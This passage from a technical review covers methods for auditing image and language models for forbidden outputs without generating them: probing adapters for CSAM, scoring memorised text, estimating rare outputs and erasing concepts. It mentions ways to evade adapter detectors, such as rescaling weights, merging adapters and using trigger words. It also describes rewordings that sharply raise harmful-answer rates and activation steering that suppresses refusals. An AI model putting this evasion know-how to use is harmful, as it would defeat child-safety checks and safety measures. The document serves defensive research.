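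The averaging matters because each draw of noise would lead to a different picture, and the activations partly reflect that picture. Over many draws these differences cancel out, leaving the adapter's general effect on the network. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the average settles on a fixed value as the number of draws grows. They also prove that a suitable classifier will eventually sort the adapters correctly if the classes' averages lie some distance apart, a condition that only experiments can check.

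Using noise instead of prompts avoids two problems. A prompt that names forbidden content could count as an attempt to generate it. The result would also depend on the prompt's wording, and an uploader may have tied the content to a word the auditor doesn't know. An auditor can also use the same noise draws for every adapter, so that any difference in the averages comes from the adapters. Other researchers improve similar methods by searching for the inputs that best separate the classes. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to, because the search might find inputs that would generate CSAM and might itself be evidence of intent.

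Leaving the prompt empty does not remove the legal risk entirely, because an adapter trained heavily on one kind of picture may still push the model toward it. "We never run the model all the way to the end", Vinith Suriyakumar said, as quoted in Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. But when Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method at the UK AI Security Institute in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, they ran the full denoising process for each adapter, using harmless adapters. An auditor who did the same with an abusive adapter could end up with a finished latent, which a court might treat as an image, so it would be safer to stop some steps early.

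### The controlled study

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on adapters they had trained themselves, using adult sexual content as a stand-in for CSAM. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult content. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL 1.0, and FLUX.1-dev, which has a different architecture. They chose the training settings at random so that a classifier could not use them to tell the two groups apart.

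They compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that reads a compressed version of the adapter's raw weights without running the model. When they split the adapters randomly into training and test groups, both methods were almost perfect. They regard this result as an upper bound, since adapters on a real platform vary in many ways that the study held fixed.

In the harder test, the researchers held out every adapter trained on one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the held-out adapters. A classifier that had only memorised the quirks of particular datasets would fail. Gaussian probing did better than raw weights on SDXL but worse on the other two models.

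The study also showed that detection depends on which part of the model the auditor records. Some adapters change only the text encoder, and recordings from the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 detected none of them. Adding recordings from the text encoder raised the detection rate for adult adapters by 28 percentage points. The gain was smaller for the two newer models.

### Content or dataset?

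If all the ordinary pictures in a study are sharp professional photographs and all the adult pictures are blurry video stills, a classifier could separate the two sets of adapters perfectly by learning how blur affects an adapter. It would then fail on adapters trained on sharp adult pictures, so anyone could evade it by using sharper photographs.

To check for this, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. Each pair had two ordinary datasets, two adult datasets, or one of each. A method that responds to the difference between ordinary and adult content should succeed on the mixed pairs but do no better than chance on the others, while one that responds to dataset quirks should succeed on every pair.

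On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing scored high when the two datasets were of different kinds and close to chance when they were of the same kind, while the raw weights were enough to tell the datasets apart in both cases. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to use both content and dataset identity. The researchers therefore distrust the raw weights' better scores on the withheld datasets, arguing that the weights contain traces of how the adapter was made, which an offender can change without changing what the adapter generates.

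The argument is weaker than it looks, because a quirk of one dataset can't help a classifier recognise adapters trained on another. If raw weights did better on withheld datasets, they must have carried something that datasets of the same kind share, most likely their content. The ability to tell two datasets apart also doesn't prove that the classifier used it to sort ordinary from adult adapters.

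Africa and colleagues tested their own method, which reads the main direction of an adapter's weight changes, more directly. They trained a bird detector on adapters made from one collection of bird photographs and tested it on adapters made from another. The detector's AUROC was 0.77, or 0.85 with the collections swapped, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both. The weights therefore carried information about birds, but part of the 0.957 came from the detector's familiarity with the source of the photographs.

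### The rescaling test

Suriyakumar and colleagues found better evidence against raw weights by studying adapters made by other people. They collected more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from a public platform, about half of them trained on adult content. At first, raw weights and Gaussian probing did about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.924.

The people who made adult adapters tended to train them longer and with settings that produce larger weight changes. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer did about as well as the one given the weights themselves, so the raw-weight classifier had probably learned largely to recognise big changes.

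Without retraining the classifiers, the researchers then rescaled the test adapters so that the change in every layer had the same overall size. Anyone who has an adapter's file can do this. The AUROC for raw weights fell to 0.832, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless adapters wrongly flagged, rose by 20%. The AUROC for Gaussian probing rose to 0.943.

The small rise probably means little, but the contrast is convincing evidence that size was a shortcut. It doesn't show that every method based on weights has this weakness. The method that Africa and colleagues propose uses only the direction of the changes, and the same kind of rescaling left its score at 0.992.

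### The test on CSAM adapters

For the main test, authorised bodies gave Suriyakumar and colleagues access to adapters specialised for CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The researchers never possessed these adapters or any CSAM, and they deliberately did not describe how the access worked. The roughly 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters came from a public platform.

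Gaussian probing detected every CSAM adapter. Detection from raw weights was much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87, which the researchers attribute to having few examples and many values per adapter. Zewe reports that Gaussian probing was "100 percent accurate" in identifying CSAM models. That figure is correct as a detection rate, but the method also flagged some of the other adapters.

A method can get a perfect score on a small sample even if its true detection rate is much lower. If the true rate is p, the chance of detecting 18 out of 18 is p¹⁸. A method that detects 90% of CSAM adapters would get a perfect score 15% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.85, so the test supports a detection rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence. The table gives the same bound for the other models.

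| Base model | CSAM adapters (all detected) | Lower bound on detection rate | Ordinary adapters flagged | Adult adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 85% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 92% | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 96% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

These bounds assume that the adapters are independent. Offenders copy and modify each other's files, so some of the 18 may have been derived from others. If the 18 were nine pairs of near-duplicates, the bound would fall from 85% to 72%.

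Some of the adult adapters that the method flagged may be correct detections, because their uploaders may have trained on CSAM without saying so. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a closer look at these files, but count the flagged ordinary adapters as errors.

The different sources of the adapters are a bigger problem. If the people who make abusive adapters tend to use the same software or start from the same modified model, a classifier could learn to recognise the software or starting model instead of the content. The check for dataset identity covered only ordinary and adult content, so it can't rule this out. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the result shows that the classes are separable in this data and should not be read as near-perfect detection in use.

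It is also uncertain how much computation the method would need in practice. The researchers used 512 draws of noise for two of the models, which takes roughly as much computation as generating 512 pictures. For a platform with 200,000 new variants a month, that would equal generating about 100 million pictures, though nobody would have to look at any of them. For FLUX.1-dev, which is much larger, they used only four draws because of the computation required and the security rules, and the method still detected all 74 adapters. It also wrongly flagged ordinary adapters most often on that model, but it is unclear whether the small number of draws was the reason.

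### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a detector that catches every abusive adapter can produce mostly false alarms if such adapters are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a platform's 200,000 new variants is specialised for CSAM, and that the detector finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 20 variants and wrongly flag about 2,000, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones, the rate found for ordinary FLUX.1-dev adapters, only about 0.2% of its flags would be right.

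Nobody knows the true proportion of abusive uploads, and it surely differs between platforms. But unless it is far higher than in this example, a platform shouldn't delete files based on a flag alone. The detector is still useful because it narrows 200,000 files to about 2,000, each a hundred times more likely to be abusive than an average upload.

Somebody then has to check the 2,000 without generating pictures. They could look at the uploader's description, the sample pictures posted with the file and the account's history, and pass the worst cases to an authorised body.

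A stricter threshold would help, but the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. Existing tests are too small to confirm such a rate. If a detector flagged none of 1,000 harmless adapters, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 0.3%. Confirming 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless adapters with no false positives.

A second detector that made different mistakes would be an easier solution. If two detectors each flagged 1% of harmless adapters and their errors were unrelated, both would flag only 0.01%, or 20 of the 200,000, and half of the joint flags would be right. Africa and colleagues tested for this independence on harmless adapters, which they sorted into seven subjects, such as birds, textures and people of different ages. Gaussian probing scored 0.986, their weight-based method scored 0.976, and combinations of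 the two scored 0.993 to 0.995. The errors were therefore partly independent, but nobody has measured whether this holds for CSAM adapters.

The same study is the main outside check on Gaussian probing. When the adapters differed only in the apparent age of the people in the training pictures, Gaussian probing scored 0.967 and the weight-based method scored 0.993. The gap was larger when the adapters differed by animal genus, at 0.860 against 0.987. The comparison may be a little unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations only from the middle of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that real uploads required recordings from several layers.

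### What Gaussian probing misses

Gaussian probing detects only direct training on the forbidden category, so it can't yet show what a base model could produce through composition. Its classifier learns from many labelled adapters for the same base model, but there are few base models and no agreed labels for them. Zewe reports that the researchers want to explore whether the method works on base models.

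The test can also miss merged adapters, because each file alone may look harmless. A platform could in principle test the combination, but it doesn't know which combinations people will load, and 200,000 adapters make about 20 billion possible pairs.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only one way of disguising an adapter, rescaling, and they ask other researchers to report weaknesses privately so that users of the method can fix them first. An adapter that responds only to a secret trigger word might evade Gaussian probing, which gives the model no words. Africa and colleagues tried their weight-based method on harmless adapters of this kind. Its score for recovering the apparent age of the people in the training pictures fell from 1.00 to 0.83, but its score for recognising the adapters trained on children was still 0.96. They also found two other evasion techniques that were moderately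 effective and withheld the details.

Training the classifier also requires examples of CSAM adapters, which most platforms and academics can't lawfully hold. An authorised body could train the classifier and share only the result, but it would have to repeat the work for every new base model.

### Estimating what a language model knows

Researchers have used probes to estimate a language model's ability more directly. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) recorded a model's activations about three quarters of the way through the network as it read the name of a person, place or other subject. They then trained a probe to predict from those activations the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

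Across six models, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions about a subject that the model answered correctly. The subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicted this much less well, with a correlation of at most 0.32. The probe can estimate that a model will answer about half the questions on Napoleon correctly, but it can't identify which ones.

Gottesman and Geva then trained one model further on text about particular subjects, which made it worse at answering questions about other subjects. For 85 of these other subjects, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the probe's estimate only changed from 46% to 49%. To test whether the model still had the information, they took activations from the middle of the retrained model and inserted them near its end, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the information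 was still in the network and the later layers had been suppressing it.

In a safety test, a model trained to withhold dangerous information may appear to lack it when prompted, even though a probe of the model's activations still finds signs of it. The probe would then overestimate what the model reveals in ordinary use, but it might better indicate what someone could extract with more effort.

### How far such probes transfer

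All these probes learn from examples of the model's successes and failures. Researchers can get such examples for a harmless subject by having the model answer questions, but they can't do this for a forbidden output. They would have to train the probe on harmless tasks and hope it also worked on the forbidden one.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction". The further a new question's activations lay in that direction, the more likely the model should be to answer it correctly.

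A direction learned from general trivia scored an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50 to 0.60, close to chance, on mathematical word problems. Directions learned from narrower sets of questions often failed to transfer, which suggests that they reflected cues specific to those questions. A probe trained on harmless chemistry questions might therefore work on dangerous ones, but a tester shouldn't assume so without testing it on a range of harmless subjects.

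A probe trained on mathematics does better on mathematics, but long reasoning makes the outcome harder to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) read one model's activations before it began to answer. At its lowest reasoning setting, the model solved 86.6% of the problems, and the probe predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.78. At the highest setting, it solved 92.0%, but the AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe raised the AUROC to 0.76, so the activations still contained some information that a linear probe couldn't extract.

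The same study found that probes were better at predicting how hard people find a problem than how often the model solves it. A probe for a dangerous task could similarly give a low score because the task is hard for humans, even though the model can do it.

*Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between reading a prompt and answering it by using activations from before the answer to forecast those during the answer, then applying a probe to the forecast. In all four groups of behaviour tested, this predicted behaviour better than probing the earlier activations directly, though some gains were small. The probes still had to be trained on activations from real answers, so the problem of finding lawful training examples for forbidden content remains.

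### Does a probe find more than the outputs show?

A probe can find information that a model almost never puts into an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe to rank correct answers above wrong ones and compared its rankings with those based on the models' output probabilities. The probe found more knowledge than the output probabilities did in all three models, by an average of 40%, with a range of 14% to 57%.

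For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. In the security game, a user who kept asking would probably need at least 1,000 queries to get one of these answers, so a high probe score doesn't mean the output is easy to get.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of this hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model appeared to hold information that its answers did not reveal.

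But the model also computes scores for "yes" and "no" before it answers. The difference between these scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without any probe. The "yes" score was always higher, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Subtracting a constant from the difference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

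The two studies don't contradict each other outright. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, including the model's own estimate of how likely an answer was to be true, and still found a gap. Recalling an obscure fact is also a different task from judging a conclusion already on the page. However, Villuri and colleagues also found that ten simple features of the visible answer could match or beat a probe when models wrote free-form answers, so a probe's score means little until researchers compare it with simpler measures.

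They also stress that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. Gottesman and Geva could settle this for their harmless facts by altering the model and seeing it give the right answers again. The same experiment on a forbidden output would produce the content the tester has to avoid.

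## Scoring an output without sampling it

A generative model computes numbers that show how well a given text or picture fits what it has learned. A tester who already has an example can run the model on it to estimate, without generating anything, how readily the model would produce it. For text, the result is a probability, so unlike the scores from activation probes, it converts directly into the expected number of attempts needed to produce that text.

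### How likely is a given passage?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one. To score an existing passage, the tester feeds it to the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually comes next. The probability of the whole passage is the product of these numbers:

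P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token k | all earlier tokens).

The vertical bar means "given". A single run through the model computes every factor, and the program never picks a token, so it generates no new text.

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone would need 580 attempts for a 95% chance of getting the passage word for word, using the formula 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the probability of success on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. Small changes in the token probabilities greatly change the number of attempts needed.

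| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 210,000 |

Length matters as much. A passage of 100 tokens at 0.9 each would take about 113,000 attempts.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, used this conversion to study how much training text a model can repeat. To check it, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

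Developers usually test for memorization more crudely, by giving the model the start of a training passage, having it choose the most probable token every time, and checking whether it reproduces the rest. One wrong token can make the test fail. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the correct token was the model's second choice at a single position, so the usual test failed, but ordinary random sampling would produce the passage 16.2% of the time. On 10,000 emails from the training data of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the usual test extracted 1.3%, while 9.04% were extractable with enough random attempts. The usual test also ranked two models in the wrong order of risk.

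The probability also depends on the sampling settings. Many services limit sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a passage that needs any other token at some step has a probability of zero. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove that limit, so a tester should score such models without it.

### Memorized books

The largest demonstration concerns copyright. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) scored 200 books with 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, gave the model the first 50 tokens and scored the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability of those next 50 tokens was at least 0.1%.

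Most of the models had memorized little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%.

The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection of books. That average would not reveal that the model contained an entire novel. Similarly, a tester who scores a random sample of forbidden texts could get a low average even if the model readily repeats a few of them.

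To check that high scores indicated memorization, Cooper and colleagues also scored books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in the book they describe in most detail reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write out the Harry Potter book, a check that can't be done with a forbidden text, and the model reproduced the book almost perfectly from the first few words.

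### One wording among many

These scores apply to one exact sequence of tokens, but rewording a dangerous instruction doesn't make it less dangerous. Suppose a model could express the instruction in a million ways, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Scoring any one of them would suggest that the model almost never gives the instruction, but it would actually do so in 1% of its answers.

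Cooper and colleagues report from later work that a model can often reproduce a passage almost word for word in a single attempt even when the exact wording has a probability of only about one in 1,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) accounts for these near matches with a version of beam search, a procedure that follows several likely continuations at once. Hayes and colleagues define a similar measure that counts all sufficiently close matches, but they note there may be too many to add up.

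A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If one harmful passage has a probability of 2%, the model produces harmful text at least 2% of the time in response to that prompt. A low score sets no upper limit on that rate. Hayes and colleagues suggest that their measure could extend to harmful content. For hazardous biology, a vetted specialist could write some passages to score, but somebody would then have to keep this small collection of hazardous texts secure.

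Exact matching is even less useful for pictures, since a slight change in brightness alters every pixel. A tester needs to know whether a model has learned what the pictures have in common.

### Comparing two models' denoising errors

The probability that a diffusion model assigns to a picture is hard to compute, but the model's error in estimating added noise is generally smaller for the kinds of picture it has learned. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this error to check whether an adapter has learned a particular person or character. They call the method Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA).

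1. Take a picture of the target concept and mix in random noise.
2. Have the fine-tuned model estimate the noise, and measure its error.
3. Have the base model do the same with the same noisy picture.
4. Subtract the base model's error from the fine-tuned model's error.
5. Repeat this at several noise levels, and compare the results with those for pictures of unrelated concepts.

In symbols, the difference at denoising step t is the average over the pictures of

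‖ε′(zₜ, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε₀(zₜ, p) − ε‖²,

where zₜ is the noisy picture, p is the prompt, ε is the noise actually added, and ε′ and ε₀ are the estimates from the fine-tuned and base models. Suppose the base model's error on a picture of a certain actor is 0.20 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.15. The difference is −0.05. If the difference for pictures of other people is around +0.01, the adapter has probably learned that actor's face.

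The subtraction matters because some pictures are easier to denoise than others, whatever the adapter has learned. In the final step, an outlier detector learns the usual range of differences from unrelated pictures and flags any concept whose difference falls outside that range. About 120 unrelated pictures were enough.

#### Why PAIA does not need the right prompt

Yuan and colleagues looked at about 100,000 adapters on a public platform and found that most did not list the trigger words tied to their concepts. The network still takes a prompt as input, and a wrong prompt could distort the errors.

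They found that the prompt strongly influences the early denoising steps but has much less influence on the late ones, when the half-finished picture already shows what it should become. The early steps also distinguish concepts better, because that is when the model determines what the picture shows. Using only the late steps would therefore reduce the prompt's influence but make concepts harder to distinguish.

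Their compromise uses the fine-tuned model as it is for the late half, but for the early half it puts back the base model's original cross-attention layers. The prompt affects the picture through these layers, so restoring them removes much of what the adapter learned about particular words while keeping its other changes. With this arrangement, a caption written by software worked almost as well as the original prompt, and an empty prompt only slightly worse.

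#### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on 320 models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they had trained on celebrities and cartoon characters. PAIA was about 92% accurate in both groups. Other methods searched for a prompt or wrote one, generated pictures from it and classified them. The best of these were 75% accurate for celebrities and 79% for cartoon characters. Once the errors for unrelated pictures were available, PAIA took 54 seconds to check a celebrity, compared with more than 19 minutes for the most accurate of the other methods.

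They then tested 690 adapters made by other people. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for film concepts to 96.9% for cartoons. Many mistakes involved closely related concepts, such as two characters from the same film.

Those tests used equal numbers of present and absent concepts. For celebrities, the reported figures imply that PAIA wrongly flagged 9 of 174 absent concepts, or about 5%. At that rate, most of its flags for a rare concept would be wrong, as with Gaussian probing. Yuan and colleagues also assume that uploaders are not trying to evade detection. In their tests, PAIA still worked on adapters tied to unrelated trigger words, but someone who knew the method could try to train an adapter that defeats it.

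#### Why it needs the forbidden images

PAIA is called "image-free" because it generates no images, but it still needs about ten pictures of the target concept, which for CSAM only an authorised body could lawfully hold. Gaussian probing needs no pictures.

Even an authorised body would first have to settle whether PAIA's calculation legally counts as generating a picture. Subtracting the network's noise estimate from a noisy picture gives a rough reconstruction of the original. PAIA only measures the error and never saves the reconstruction, but its calculation comes closer to generating a picture than reading activations from random noise does.

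PAIA also may not work on so broad a category. The tests mostly involved recognisable people and characters, which look much the same from one picture to the next. Ten abusive images might represent only a small part of what an adapter has learned, and an adapter trained on different victims in different settings might not stand out. PAIA's failures with related concepts are also a concern, because an adapter trained on adult pornography shares many visual features with one trained on CSAM.

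PAIA may be better suited to finding adapters that depict a particular child. With the family's consent, an authorised body could use ordinary photographs of that child, without needing any abusive ones. A positive result would show that the adapter had learned the child's face, but not that it produced sexual images. Even so, if a stranger had made an adapter of a known victim, that would be reason enough to investigate.

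PAIA cannot test a base model because it measures only what fine-tuning has changed. It also doesn't estimate how many attempts a user would need.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A company that handles billions of requests may care about an output that occurs once in 100 million. Ordinary sampling can't measure such a rate, because a test of affordable size will almost always find nothing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of measuring it low-probability estimation. They want to know

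Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1].

Here D is a distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output for input x, and C is a test that gives 1 if the output has the unwanted property and 0 otherwise. Hayes and Cooper fix the input and ask how often random sampling gives a particular output. Wu and Hilton have the model always choose its most probable token, so only the inputs are random.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. An output counted as unwanted if the next token was a particular one. The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation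 method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs.

#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and the tester changes the distribution so that this input turns up once in ten draws. Each appearance then counts as 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001 of a success. In 1,000 draws the input appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.001, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the original rate of one in a million.

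The method works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton guided their search with the model's internal gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the target token. They point out that this is essentially red teaming. For CSAM, it would mean searching for prompts that generate illegal images, which could count as an attempt to produce them.

#### Extrapolating from activations

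The alternative is to run the model on ordinary inputs, study the distribution of its activations, and calculate how often they would fall in the region that produces the unwanted token. This method doesn't require finding an input that produces the token.

The better of the two versions that Wu and Hilton tested splits each recorded list of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is at best roughly true.

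Importance sampling, the method least suited to forbidden content, gave the most accurate estimates in these experiments, followed by the splitting method. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed a bell-shaped distribution, was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still expect extrapolation to be more accurate in some cases. For example, if a model scrambled its input like a secure code, it would be practically impossible to find an input that triggers a given output, but one could still estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambled result as random.

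#### A newer estimator

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) offers another way to avoid searching for inputs, which is to split one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires passing six thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, its probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating six probabilities of 10% is far easier than estimating a probability of one in a million directly.

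The program starts with many lists of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top-ranked token. It discards the lists that score below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats with a higher threshold. The changed activations must remain plausible under a statistical model fitted to ordinary inputs. The estimate is the product of the fractions of lists kept in each round.

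Parulekar and Liu also changed how to grade such estimates. Wu and Hilton had used a penalty of

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

for an estimate p when the true probability is q. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. But an estimate of zero makes the formula divide by zero, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real test. The new penalty is

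∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more heavily underestimating a risk is penalized than overestimating it. When α is 1.5, the two errors are penalized about equally. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula is the same as the old one.

The best method depended on α, which sets the relative weight of underestimates and overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new estimator beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the splitting method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the splitting method beat the new estimator because the splitting method tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, but a platform that can investigate only a few files might not.

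Both activation methods avoid the triggering input, but they still construct internal states that would lead to the target. This is harmless when the target is a single token, but in an image generator the equivalent state might be a latent that decodes into an illegal image. There would also be no simple margin to score, because whether a picture is CSAM depends on the whole picture, and a classifier that could judge it would probably need illegal training data. The artificial states also may not correspond to any real input, and Parulekar and Liu say their method is not a formal safety certification.

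### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may be able to measure the risk of 1,000 prompts but need to know about 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in the larger group will be in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability of a chosen harmful output. They use the ten highest probabilities to fit a line that shows how the maximum grows with the number of prompts, then extend it to the larger group.

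If p is the highest probability of the forbidden output among n prompts, then −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The trend is therefore roughly a straight line only when log(−log p) is plotted against log n. The following figures are invented.

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | one in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | one in 10,000 |
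| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1.7% |

Someone who tested 1,000 prompts might never see a harmful answer, but could still predict that a deployment with 100 times as many prompts would include one that produces a harmful answer once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the group sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modeled all the probabilities with a standard bell curve.

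Most of these tests scored one fixed sentence for each substance, which required no sampling but missed every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore generated 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and 75% of them were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. But this version produces the harmful answers it is meant to forecast.

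### When the user changes the question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of harmful complete answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. They altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and used importance sampling to calculate how often the original would give them. The method is useful where testers are allowed to read harmful text, but unsuitable for a forbidden output, because it deliberately produces more of that output.

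Their results also show that a prompt with a low score can score much higher when reworded. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of answering the original request harmfully, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer fell from about 3 million to 15.

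Angell and colleagues could use a sample of 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst result among the unseen ones. This worked because both groups came from the same source. Jones and colleagues also assume a shared source, and did not test what happens when people change their prompts in response to the model's refusals, as someone trying to get forbidden content would.

With open weights, a user can train the model further. A tester could score the model again after that training, but each score would apply only to the version tested.

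## Trying to recover erased concepts

A developer who can't afford to retrain a model can try to erase a concept from it. A recovery attack tests whether the erasure survives unusual inputs or further training. Only an authorised body could lawfully try this with CSAM, so researchers erase churches, parachutes, painters' styles and celebrities' faces, try to recover them, and use the results to judge the erasure method.

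### How erasure changes a model

Many erasure methods change how the prompt affects the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does this by rewriting weights in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt acts on the picture. It finds the new weights in a single calculation, with no training. After an edit to erase churches, for example, the word "church" has roughly the effect that some other word used to have. The calculation also changes the effects of a chosen list of other words as little as possible.

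Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the network instead. Let ε(x, t) be the network's noise estimate for a half-finished picture x at step t when the prompt is empty, and let ε(x, c, t) be its estimate when the prompt names the concept c. The difference between them is the push that the prompt gives toward the concept. ESD trains the network until its estimate with the prompt is close to

ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)],

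where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original estimate is 0.30 without the prompt and 0.50 with it, so the prompt adds 0.20. If η is 1, the new target is 0.10. The word "church" now pushes the picture away from churches as hard as it used to push toward them.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each picture away from the unwanted concept during generation without changing the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can skip the steering. Two later methods, RECE and STEREO, guard against attacks by searching for inputs that still produce the concept and removing those too. The crudest method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the network worse at generating pictures of the concept.

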